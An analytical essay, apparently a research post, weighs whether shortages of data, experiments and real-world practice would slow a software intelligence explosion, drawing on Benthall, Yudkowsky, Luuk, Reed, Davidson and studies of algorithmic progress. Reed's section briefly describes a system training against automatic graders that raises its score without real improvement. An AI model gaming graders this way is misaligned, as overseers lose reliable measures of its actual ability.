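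This exaggerates the difference, since no 20-year-old knows as many subjects or languages as the model does. A fairer test is to give a model about as much text as a child gets. Mandal and colleagues used 100 million tokens, or about 70 million words, which a child hearing 30,000 words a day would reach in six years. After 960 passes over this text, their best ensemble correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, most with four possible answers. It scored 68% on questions about everyday physical tasks, which had two options each. Most teenagers would do much better, after perhaps two or three times as many words.

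People also learn practical skills from much less practice than AI systems need. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. But the teenager has already spent 16 years watching how things move and how people behave, and that experience is training data too, even though it isn't text. It can't fully explain the difference between people and AI systems, because people who are blind from birth also learn language and abstract subjects from far fewer words than a model needs.

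A stronger objection is that evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a child may begin with much of what a model has to learn from data. On this view, the human example does not show that anyone could train a good model on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have supplied directly. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs of up to 2 bits each, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. DeepSeek's training text, at 4 bytes per token, comes to about 132 terabytes, more than 170,000 times as much. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so it cannot hold nearly as many facts as a trained model. It could contain a good way of learning and some useful starting assumptions, such as that the world consists of lasting objects. Evolution also could not have prepared people specifically for programming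 or modern mathematics, which are too recent. Forethought observes that the human way of learning developed for hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory.

A short description can still be very hard to find. The genome may be small because evolution went through an enormous number of designs and very few survived. If AI developers had to repeat a search on that scale, knowing that a better learning algorithm exists would not help them much. But they can examine why a method failed and design the next one accordingly, whereas a failure in evolution provides little information beyond the animal leaving fewer offspring.

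The objection therefore weakens the human example but does not refute it. Humans show that efficient learning is possible from a compact starting point, but not how much computation it would take to find such a starting point. Evolution also acted on living animals in real surroundings, and a search that uses only saved text may miss abilities that depend on acting in the world.

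## What must be learned from observation and practice

Some facts cannot be inferred from existing records, so a system can learn them only after someone has observed them. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) used this limit to argue against an intelligence explosion. Benthall argued that a system that improves only its own program soon runs out of ways to predict the world better, and then needs faster hardware or better data, both of which must come from outside.

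### Benthall's argument

Benthall concentrates on prediction because so many other abilities depend on it. Breaking into a network takes predictions about how its computers will respond, and persuading someone takes predictions about that person. An ideal predictor would follow Bayes' theorem:

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is the probability the predictor assigns to the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D given H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the average probability of the data across all the hypotheses. Suppose one coin in a hundred has two heads, and a coin picked at random lands heads five times in a row. A fair coin does that once in 32 tries on average, so the probability that this coin has two heads rises from 1% to about 24%.

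Benthall lists four ways to improve such a predictor:

| Factor | How it could improve | Limit, according to Benthall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Fewer approximations in the calculation | A perfect calculation |
| Speed | A faster way to calculate | The hardware |
| Prior | Better starting probabilities | The system cannot improve them intelligently |
| Data | More informative observations | None, but they depend on the system's surroundings |

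Benthall returns to Bostrom's equation, in which progress equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If a system's optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year. That could happen if a system first used up the informative data that was easy to get and then had to search harder for more. Benthall concludes that the probability of an intelligence explosion may be negligible, but grants that the argument is not decisive.

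Steady growth could still be very fast, though. The equation does not specify how much the system gains each year, and a large enough constant gain would overwhelm human institutions.

### How well the premises hold up

The argument works only if systems are already close to the limits on accuracy and speed, and they are far from them. If a predictor is unsure about 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible combinations of answers. At one operation per combination, the 100,000 chips in the worked example would need about 1,000 years to go through them all. Every real system therefore approximates, and the approximations could be much better. Epoch AI estimates that computing needs halved every eight months, which implies a gain of about 90,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, although some of it came from better training text.

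Benthall's claim about the prior is true by definition. The prior is whatever the system assumes before it learns from data, so any good reason to change it would count as data. But the system may already have that data. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. If the system starts with no idea how biased coins tend to be, it should put the chance of another head at 80%. If it instead bases its prior on old records showing that nearly all coins are close to fair, and those records count as much as 100 evenly split flips of this coin, it should put the chance at 51%.

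AI researchers do something similar when they adjust a training method. For example, weight decay works much like a prior that favors small parameters. Kim and colleagues trained better models on the same text by increasing weight decay. An AI system could run experiments like this on itself, using saved text.

The claim about data holds up best. A system cannot observe the world without interacting with it or relying on someone who has. Benthall adds that more data can make predictions worse if it comes from a biased sample, but lists the difficulty of getting better data as "unknown" because it depends on the system's surroundings. A system with a large data overhang could improve for some time before it needed new observations, because it could use those people have already made. The argument shows that a system would eventually depend on outside data, but not that it would be near that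 point when it began to improve itself.

### The falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) complained that people who hear that a quantity has a limit assume the limit is of a familiar size. A supernova's power is also limited, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

Yudkowsky makes the point with a story. The stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit (a single yes-or-no signal) every second. In about seven weeks they send 4.2 million bits, which encode a picture, and a new picture arrives every ten years. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 and devote most of their brainpower to the problem. From the first picture they theorize that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

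Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's simpler theory more likely.

Yudkowsky accepts that each new bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore at best single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. A small webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains more than 7 million bits. That would be more than enough to identify a short physical law if the bits depended on which law was true.

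titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that hardly any of them do. A second frame could reveal that the apple is a solid object, because its middle and its edges shift by different amounts as it turns. A third could reveal that it is speeding up. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimeters by the second and 22 by the third. More frames would confirm that the acceleration is constant, but after that they would be almost entirely redundant.

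Many theories predict a constant acceleration. For example, the ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. titotal estimates that two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10^-12 newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. The attraction would move them only about a nanometer in ten seconds, which is still roughly ten times titotal's figure. To explain the video with Newton's theory, the system would have to assume an enormous unseen planet below the picture, so simpler explanations would look better.

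People settled these questions with observations made for the purpose. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. The evidence for general relativity included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and photographs of starlight bending near the sun during an eclipse. titotal also says that the essay's pictures of apples and grass are computer-generated, and that the programs that made them contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity.

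The two writers disagree partly because Yudkowsky says only that the system would consider general relativity as a hypothesis, while titotal takes this to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability. With unlimited computing power, a system could list every simple theory before it saw any frames. But it would need evidence to tell which theory is right, and titotal shows that the frames of the apple provide very little. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's broader point that people miss much of what they could learn from their data.

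titotal acknowledges that no real AI would have so little to go on. A system trained on the web has probably read about Mercury's orbit and Cavendish's measurements. For such a system, it matters more whether it can find laws that the existing records imply but nobody has noticed.

### Missing data or missing ideas

Researchers have started to test this by withholding later knowledge from a model. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), describes several attempts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about physical effects that scientists could already observe. The model once suggested that light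 breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old texts without explaining the effects.

These tests are hard to run properly. Another team's model, whose training data was supposed to stop at 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some of its source texts had the wrong dates. Hla's result is also weak evidence about the best models of 2026, because an independent researcher has far less computing power than a leading developer.

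In a cleaner test, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity it had learned. It had learned a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. More observation would not obviously have helped, because the orbits already followed a single simple law that the model failed to find.

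Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes a similar point about Einstein, who had very little data that conflicted with Newton's theory. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by generalizing from observations and had to leap to a new explanation. Zahavy argues that language models cannot make such leaps because of how they work.

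That last claim looks too strong, at least for mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan told reporters that it had introduced some small new abstractions. But if Zahavy is right about Einstein, Benthall underestimated how far better thinking can go with little data. Einstein's theory still had to be tested, and astronomers had to wait until 1919 for a suitable eclipse.

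### How long the tests take

Waiting for test results is central to a simulation by Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a superintelligent system could think of hypotheses very quickly but would still have to wait for experiments to show which were right. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A promising drug takes days or weeks to make, weeks or months to test for toxicity, and years to test in patients.

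The simulated agent repeats four steps:

1. It lists the untested hypotheses that it can test. Some become testable only after it has confirmed others.
2. With probability β, it picks the best hypothesis on the list. Otherwise it picks one at random.
3. It tests that hypothesis, which takes a fixed amount of time.
4. If the hypothesis is useful, the agent adds it to its knowledge, which may make other hypotheses testable.

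Luuk treats β as the agent's intelligence. A "regular" agent has a β of 0.1, a "superintelligent" one 0.9, and a perfect one 1. If a share r of the hypotheses on the list are useful, the agent's chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β) × r. Dividing one agent's chance by another's shows how much faster it finds the next useful hypothesis:

| Share of hypotheses that are useful | Speedup from superintelligence (0.9 against 0.1) |
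| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 6.2 times |
| 1% | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 9 times |

Intelligence helps most when nearly every idea is wrong, because the regular agent then wastes most of its tests. Even then, the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

Luuk ran the simulation 100 times for each setting. In the settings below, the agents started with 10 of 100 real hypotheses confirmed, and Luuk added nine useless hypotheses for every real one. The table gives the average time the agents took to make all the discoveries they could.

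| Agent | Each test takes 1 time unit | Each test takes 100 time units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect | 9.4 | 902 |

The perfect agent took 902 time units with slow tests and 9.4 with fast ones, but it ran about nine tests in both cases, so the gap comes almost entirely from Luuk's decision to make the slow tests take 100 times as long. The table also shows how much testing speed can matter, since a regular agent with fast tests finished in a tenth of the time a perfect agent needed with slow tests.

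The ninefold cap also depends on the values of β. Luuk simulated a "naive" agent with a β of 0.009. The superintelligent agent could in theory be 100 times faster than the naive one, and was about 55 times faster in the simulation. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale, so we can't use the cap to estimate how much faster than people a real system could make discoveries.

Other assumptions affect the total time more, such as the assumption that the agent runs one test at a time. A real laboratory can run many at once. Luuk replies that parallel tests do not shorten the wait for any one result, and that some tests depend on earlier ones. Both points are true, but they mean that the total time depends more on the number of successive rounds than on the number of tests. If the nine slow tests fell into three rounds of three, an agent with three laboratories could finish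 in 300 time units.

The simulation also lets each test settle only one hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would add little, because the perfect agent already runs close to the minimum number of tests. But that minimum follows from the limit of one hypothesis per test. If one experiment could settle three hypotheses, three experiments could replace nine tests.

Luuk calls the fixed testing time the model's strongest assumption, and acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster. An agent would have to test the instruments too, but only once. The simulation also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

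Even without those assumptions, the time needed for testing limits progress. If progress requires ten rounds of testing, one after another, and each round takes a year, it will take at least ten years. A more intelligent system might need fewer rounds, or find a quicker test for some of them. But it could not learn the five-year survival rate of patients on a new drug in a week, unless it found an earlier sign that reliably predicted survival. Many software tests, by contrast, finish in seconds.

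### Skills that nobody has written down

People also know how to do many things that they cannot fully explain. This tacit knowledge is hard to learn from text alone. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would therefore not quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything.

Reed starts by observing that models become good at what they get to practice. In 2026 they could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but could not do a lawyer's job. Mechanize, a company that makes reinforcement learning environments, says an engineer spends about a week building each one to correct a single weakness observed in a leading model. If every skill takes this much work, progress in one area will not improve the others.

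For most jobs, Reed adds, the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Programming is an exception because the code on the web is the work itself. Reed says that Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but plays it rather badly. Reed thinks greater sample efficiency would not solve this, because a learner cannot learn from data that does not exist.

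Reed also doubts that a system could simulate the missing practice, because it would have trouble judging success at a task it did not yet understand. On SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system training itself against such graders could keep raising its score without getting much better at the job. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

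Finally, some information does not exist until people act. For example, no data center contains customers' responses to a product they have never seen. Reed compares this to spending weeks on a plan for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and finding it useless about five minutes in.

The argument about customers is convincing, but it does not show how much real-world data a system would need. A company can often learn a lot from a small trial, and copies of an AI system could pool their experience. If 10,000 copies each spent one working day with a different customer, they would collect about 40 years of work experience. Reed could fairly reply that this is exactly the kind of deployment the essay says is necessary, in which case the disagreement is about how long that deployment would take.

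Reed's claim that the data does not exist is also too sweeping. Text about a job helps somewhat, since a trainee who has read the textbook usually needs less practice. Another weakness of the chess comparison is that a system that knows the rules of chess can practice against itself. The comparison fits jobs like negotiation better, where nobody can write down all the rules.

### How many examples a skill takes

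The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from how AI companies now train their models. They hire experts for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and set grading standards. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

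Even if pretraining only gives a model what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should then learn new skills about as easily as an educated adult, who can learn another programming language without a large team of expert teachers.

People use many thousands of times less text than leading models do, and larger models of the current kind would not close that gap either. Suppose a developer starts with the best balance of model size and data for its budget, then makes the model infinitely large. This removes the scaling formula's penalty for limited size, so the penalty for limited data can rise by the same amount without making the model worse. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that the larger model could match the original with about a tenth of the data. The reduction is closer to a factor of 8.5 with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, and about 7 with the corrected ones.

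People learn physical skills from far less data than AI systems do. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended work with one.

Inefficient learning can still be profitable, because a model needs to learn a skill only once and its developer can then sell that skill in billions of sessions. Dwarkesh Patel therefore expects current methods to keep automating common tasks at a profit. They are less suited to jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, because nobody can prepare examples of those problems in advance.

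### Would a better learner work outside the data center?

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that today's algorithms would need far too much data to learn every job, but he expects automated AI research to produce an algorithm that can learn from as little data as a person does.

Critics doubt that a learner developed on computer tasks would work on real-world ones, because trained models often perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. Davidson replies that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models. A model that has learned chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control.

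These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new area, but not that it needs little data there. Transformers can control robots, for example, but only after training on vast numbers of demonstrations. The human brain is better evidence for Davidson's view, since people use the same brain to learn both physics and medicine from few examples.

Davidson suggests checking for this kind of transfer during development. Researchers could develop a learner on programming and mathematics, then see how quickly it picks up a video game, specialized accounting software or an awkward government computer system. They could also include a few real-world tasks. Reed objects that nobody can tell which learner is better without a varied set of real problems. This objection seems fairly weak for office work, because so much of it already happens on computers. The objection is stronger for jobs that involve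 handling objects or dealing with people face to face, where a company would have fewer realistic tests.

### Recording people at work

Even an efficient learner would need some examples of each job. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. In four months, they would record about 300 years of experience of each job.

The largest companies could afford the recordings. Suppose participants in 1,000 different jobs each get $50 an hour for 40 hours a week. Seventeen weeks of recordings would cost about $34 billion, or roughly 5% of what five technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

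But unlike a long career, 300 years of experience collected in four months would never show both a decision and a result that came five years later. Something that happens once in a century of work would also turn up only about three times. Davidson acknowledges that highly specialized roles would take longer, because the system might have to follow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

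The development of self-driving cars suggests that safety and other practical concerns can also slow real-world learning. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that driving systems took decades to develop, while AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. Developers could not let cars learn by crashing, and such constraints limited how fast each version could learn from the last.

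A more efficient learner would avoid part of this delay. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training. A system that learned as efficiently as the teenager would need far less time on the road.

An AI that learned to drive from less data would still have to be shown to be safe. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A thousand cars averaging 30 miles an hour around the clock would take almost 14 months, and 10,000 cars would take about six weeks. Better learning would not reduce the miles required, but a larger fleet would cover them sooner.

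### Companies that refuse to share

The recording plan assumes that employers would agree to it, and Davidson regards this as the larger uncertainty. A company's private data often gives it an advantage over its competitors. If an AI developer trained a model on that data and sold the model to everyone, the company would lose that advantage. Developers now win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

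Davidson expects that some companies reluctant to sell their data would do so for a high enough price. An AI system trained on a company's data could create far more value across the economy than the company could earn alone, so the developer could pay more than the company's expected future profits. Some chief executives might still refuse because they want to keep running their business or think their data is worth more than the offer.

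Others might hold out for a larger share. In an example from Forethought's newsletter, the sandwich industry consists of a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company, each making a profit of $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company would take $4 because everyone would still depend on it. The two sellers would be left with $1 between them, half of what they made before. Even if all three agreed to sell and split the $9 equally, each would be tempted to back out, since it would make $4 by holding out and only $3 by selling.

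One way around this is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. A company that refused would then keep its original $1, so it would do better to sign and get $3. This might work for three companies, but it would be much harder to arrange for thousands.

Davidson considers exclusive arrangements more promising. A developer could train a copy of its model on one company's data and let only that company use the copy. The company would keep its advantage, although the system would learn more slowly than if several companies pooled their data. The deal could still fail if the company did not trust the developer or employees resisted training their own replacements. Privacy law might delay deals in heavily regulated industries, but Davidson doubts it would be a major barrier, because companies already store sensitive records with outside cloud providers.

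Once one company in an industry had a capable AI system, competition would make it hard for its rivals to hold out. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. His guess is much less certain than the claim that learning algorithms transfer, because it also depends on how quickly thousands of companies would change their minds.

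A developer that could not buy the data might produce it by running its own business. Reed suggests that Anthropic, for example, could build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Anthropic would not need another company's permission, but it would have to wait for the factories to open.

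## Would lack of data stop AI that does AI research?

AI research depends much less on factories and customers than most work does. Nearly all of it happens on computers that the developer controls, so an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result by itself. Such a system could become far better at AI research while it still lacked data on most other jobs. In September 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought concluded that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it.

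### Davidson's argument

Davidson starts from the moment when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. People and AI systems have different strengths, so together they might do ten times as much research work as the people alone. If research work and computing power contribute equally to software progress, software would then improve about three times as fast, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

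A lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few examples of good research judgment, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. If skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly between tasks, developers might have to build training tasks for most parts of the research process, or record their own researchers at work. So far, the lack of data has not prevented rapid automation. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

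For the explosion itself, Davidson considers data quantity, quality and coverage separately, and quantity worries him least. Software progress means reaching the same ability with less computing power and less data, so it does not need ever larger training sets. A developer with fixed computing power could not train on vastly more data anyway. Davidson expects some increase from reinforcement learning, where a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a single score. Scoring the intermediate steps would let the model learn more from each task, but a developer could make that improvement only once.

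Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have improved their data by removing bad text, hiring experts to demonstrate their work, and turning existing software into training tasks. All of these methods copy skill that people already have. Davidson calls the best data that people can easily supply the "human-quality ceiling". A system above that ceiling would have to make its own better examples, by thinking for longer or by practicing on harder tasks. He thinks this would work but take more effort and computing power. He adds that developers' data is already close to the ceiling in some areas. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect. He finds that plausible but gives no measurements.

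An AI that does AI research would lack human literature about its own inventions. Today's models learned about the transformer from such literature. New programming languages and new ways of organizing research would also make existing training tasks out of date. The system could therefore fall behind human researchers on methods it invented, even if it matched them on the methods it inherited. Adding its own paper about an invention to the next training run would not help much, because current models need many varied examples. Its developer could stick to familiar methods, but would then give up the improvements that new ones bring.

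Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax", and expects it to disappear once AI systems learn from as few examples as people do. After that, the systems would probably be better than people at adopting new methods, because thousands of copies of a system could practice a new technique at the same time and soon have more experience with it than any person.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that an explosion could begin before then. The reader argued that good research judgment has to keep up with a changing field, so a system that learns slowly from new examples would always be behind. Davidson's essay partly answers this. People would keep doing the parts of research for which data is scarce, and a company without people could compensate with constant checking and very long thinking. That explains how AI systems could match a human team despite poor judgment, but it is less clear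 that progress would then keep accelerating, because the slow parts of the work would take up a growing share of the time.

Overall, Davidson would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgment rather than a calculated estimate.

### Does the handicap stay the same?

Davidson illustrates the delay with an intelligence explosion that takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make everything take 50% longer, the first stage takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

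This works because the handicap is the same at both stages. If instead the first improvement took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, even an endless series would finish within 24 months. The table shows the effects of different handicaps.

| Handicap | First four steps, in months | All steps together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | 36 months |
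| Grows by a factor of 1.5 with each step | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.06 | 48 months |
| Doubles with each step | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |

If the handicap grows by a factor of 1.5, each step still takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If it doubles, all steps take the same time and progress is steady. If it more than doubles, progress slows down.

Steps that halve in length are a generous assumption, though. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, calculate that after full automation each doubling of software quality might take 76% as long as the last, starting from 4.5 months. Their calculation leaves out limits on data and computing power. If a data handicap grew with each doubling, the results would be:

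| Growth of the handicap per doubling | Time for nine doublings | Tenth doubling compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 months | 12 times as fast |
| 10% | 22 months | 5 times as fast |
| 20% | 29 months | 2.3 times as fast |
| 32% | 41 months | No faster |

A handicap that grew by only about a third per doubling would therefore prevent any acceleration. A constant 50% handicap would stretch the 17 months to 26, but progress would still accelerate.

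The handicap from poor coverage would probably grow at first. The system's first invention would fit into a field that people have written about at length, but after several inventions, much less of the human literature would still apply. Once none of it applied, coverage could not get any worse. If the handicap in the 24-month example grew by a factor of 1.5 at the second step and again at the third, then stayed there, the total would be 34.5 months, well within Davidson's factor of two.

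The quality handicap is harder to predict. If a system always had to think ten times as long as usual to produce a better example, the handicap would stay the same. But people can check data only up to a certain level, and the further a system moved beyond that level, the more mistakes might get into its training data. A better system would also be a better checker, so the error rate could rise or fall, and nobody has measured it for systems above human level.

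Davidson also describes how passing the ceiling could help. Data may get steadily harder to improve as it approaches the best human work. If so, the past trend already includes that slowdown, and progress beyond the ceiling would accelerate more than the forecasts suggest. He thinks this is less likely, because copying a skill from people seems quite different from creating one that nobody has.

### How much past progress came from better data?

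Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate from past software progress. If much of that progress came from better human data, the forecasts may include gains that automated researchers could not repeat. Davidson accepts that this would make the forecasts, including his own, too aggressive.

The estimate that computing needs halved about every eight months (8.4, more exactly) comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They treated better algorithms as having the same effect as extra parameters or extra data, and combined the two like this:

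1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T is the time better algorithms take to have the same effect as doubling computing power. T_N and T_D are the corresponding times for doubling the parameters and doubling the data. If T_N were 21 months and T_D were 14, T would be 8.4 months. But T could also be 8.4 months if algorithms made parameters more useful and did nothing for data. Davidson's claim that software progress reduces the need for data therefore depends on how much of that progress comes from making data more useful.

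Anson Ho returned to the 2024 analysis in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The analysis had attributed most of the gain to better use of data, but Ho now calls that weak evidence because the ranges were very wide and small changes to the fitting method could reverse the result. The formula also can't show whether a token became more useful because the model learns better or because the developer chose better text. Only better learning would clearly reduce a system's dependence on human data.

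In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They started from Ho and colleagues' figure of a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. (If the computing power needed had halved every eight months, the gain would be about 90,000-fold, but such totals are very sensitive to the rate.) They trained small transformers with individual improvements removed, to see how much computing power each had saved. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

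The larger gains depended on scale. One came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Another gain came when developers adopted Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing parameters and data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

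This is only tentative evidence that better data contributed little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data selection at a factor of three or less, but left it out of their totals because they considered the figure so uncertain. They also measured progress by how well models predict text, and better training data may improve a model's ability to solve problems much more than it improves that score. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the results for leading models are extrapolations across about five orders of magnitude of computing power.

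Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most recent gains in AI came from better data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mainly to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much more similar to the tasks developers use to test models. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing this by training both old and new designs on both old and new data.

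Patel and Han ran essentially this experiment and found that better text brought a larger gain than better model designs. The two gains were mostly independent. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year with both and 1.24 a year with better designs alone, so progress without better data would have been a little less than half as fast. They studied mainly the selection of web text, so synthetic data and expert demonstrations might add to data's share of the gain, but larger models might depend less on careful selection.

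If half of past progress came from human data, losing that source of gains could prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers use a number called r to describe how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. Doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and after full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If half of the gains behind those estimates came from human data and then stopped, r would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress would slow.

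Davidson does not expect the gains to stop. If AI systems can still improve their data but need more effort for each improvement, the explosion is slower, but r can stay the same. His conclusion therefore depends less on how much data contributed in the past than on whether AI systems can make better data than people do. The synthetic-data experiments are somewhat encouraging, but they mostly involve small models and data worse than the best human work.

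AI systems could also speed up ordinary data selection. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that much of this work is training models on different selections of data and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do well. But the gains from repeatedly selecting from the same web pages eventually run out.

### The supply of training tasks

As good web text becomes scarce, developers rely more on reinforcement learning environments. Millidge mentions near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, where models can practice shopping or booking a room without affecting real people. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including these environments.

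It is hard to say how much of this money buys scarce expertise. According to Forethought, Mercor, a marketplace that connects developers with experts, was reportedly bringing in about $2 billion a year in revenue by mid-2026, and the data company Surge AI about $1 billion. These revenues include the companies' own margins, less skilled work, and sales to customers other than AI developers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found hardly any public estimates of what developers spend on data.

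A rough calculation suggests that a leading developer could easily afford 10,000 environments. If the week that a Mechanize engineer spends on each one costs $10,000, they would cost $100 million and keep about 200 engineers busy for a year. Finding enough people who can design good tasks is probably a bigger obstacle than money, particularly since each new model has different weaknesses. AI systems could relieve this shortage by doing most of the building. If they did nine-tenths of the work, the same engineers could produce ten times as many environments.

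AI research has an advantage here because a developer can turn records of its own past experiments into tasks with known answers. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems can quickly test whether a change to a training method helped. It is much harder to build tasks that teach a system to choose a good research program, because a useful score might arrive only after months of work and a developer completes few large training runs in a year. A shortage of environments would therefore slow progress in research judgment more than in engineering skill.

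Millidge takes the need for so much expert work as a sign that current models lack something essential. He argues that if experts have to cover every skill one by one, progress will be slow and expensive, and a sudden jump to superintelligence is unlikely. This is a strong objection to the idea that buying more environments would lead to superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's view, because he expects automated researchers to find a better way of learning.

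### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI development is to accelerating on its own, with no growth in human labor or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its parts, so weakening any one part weakens the whole loop.

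An AI system's capability depends on its algorithms, its training data, and the computing power used to train it. If data is scarce, a better algorithm may raise capability by less than it otherwise would. In a slower feedback loop through the economy, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data and computing power. Wider use of AI can also generate new data.

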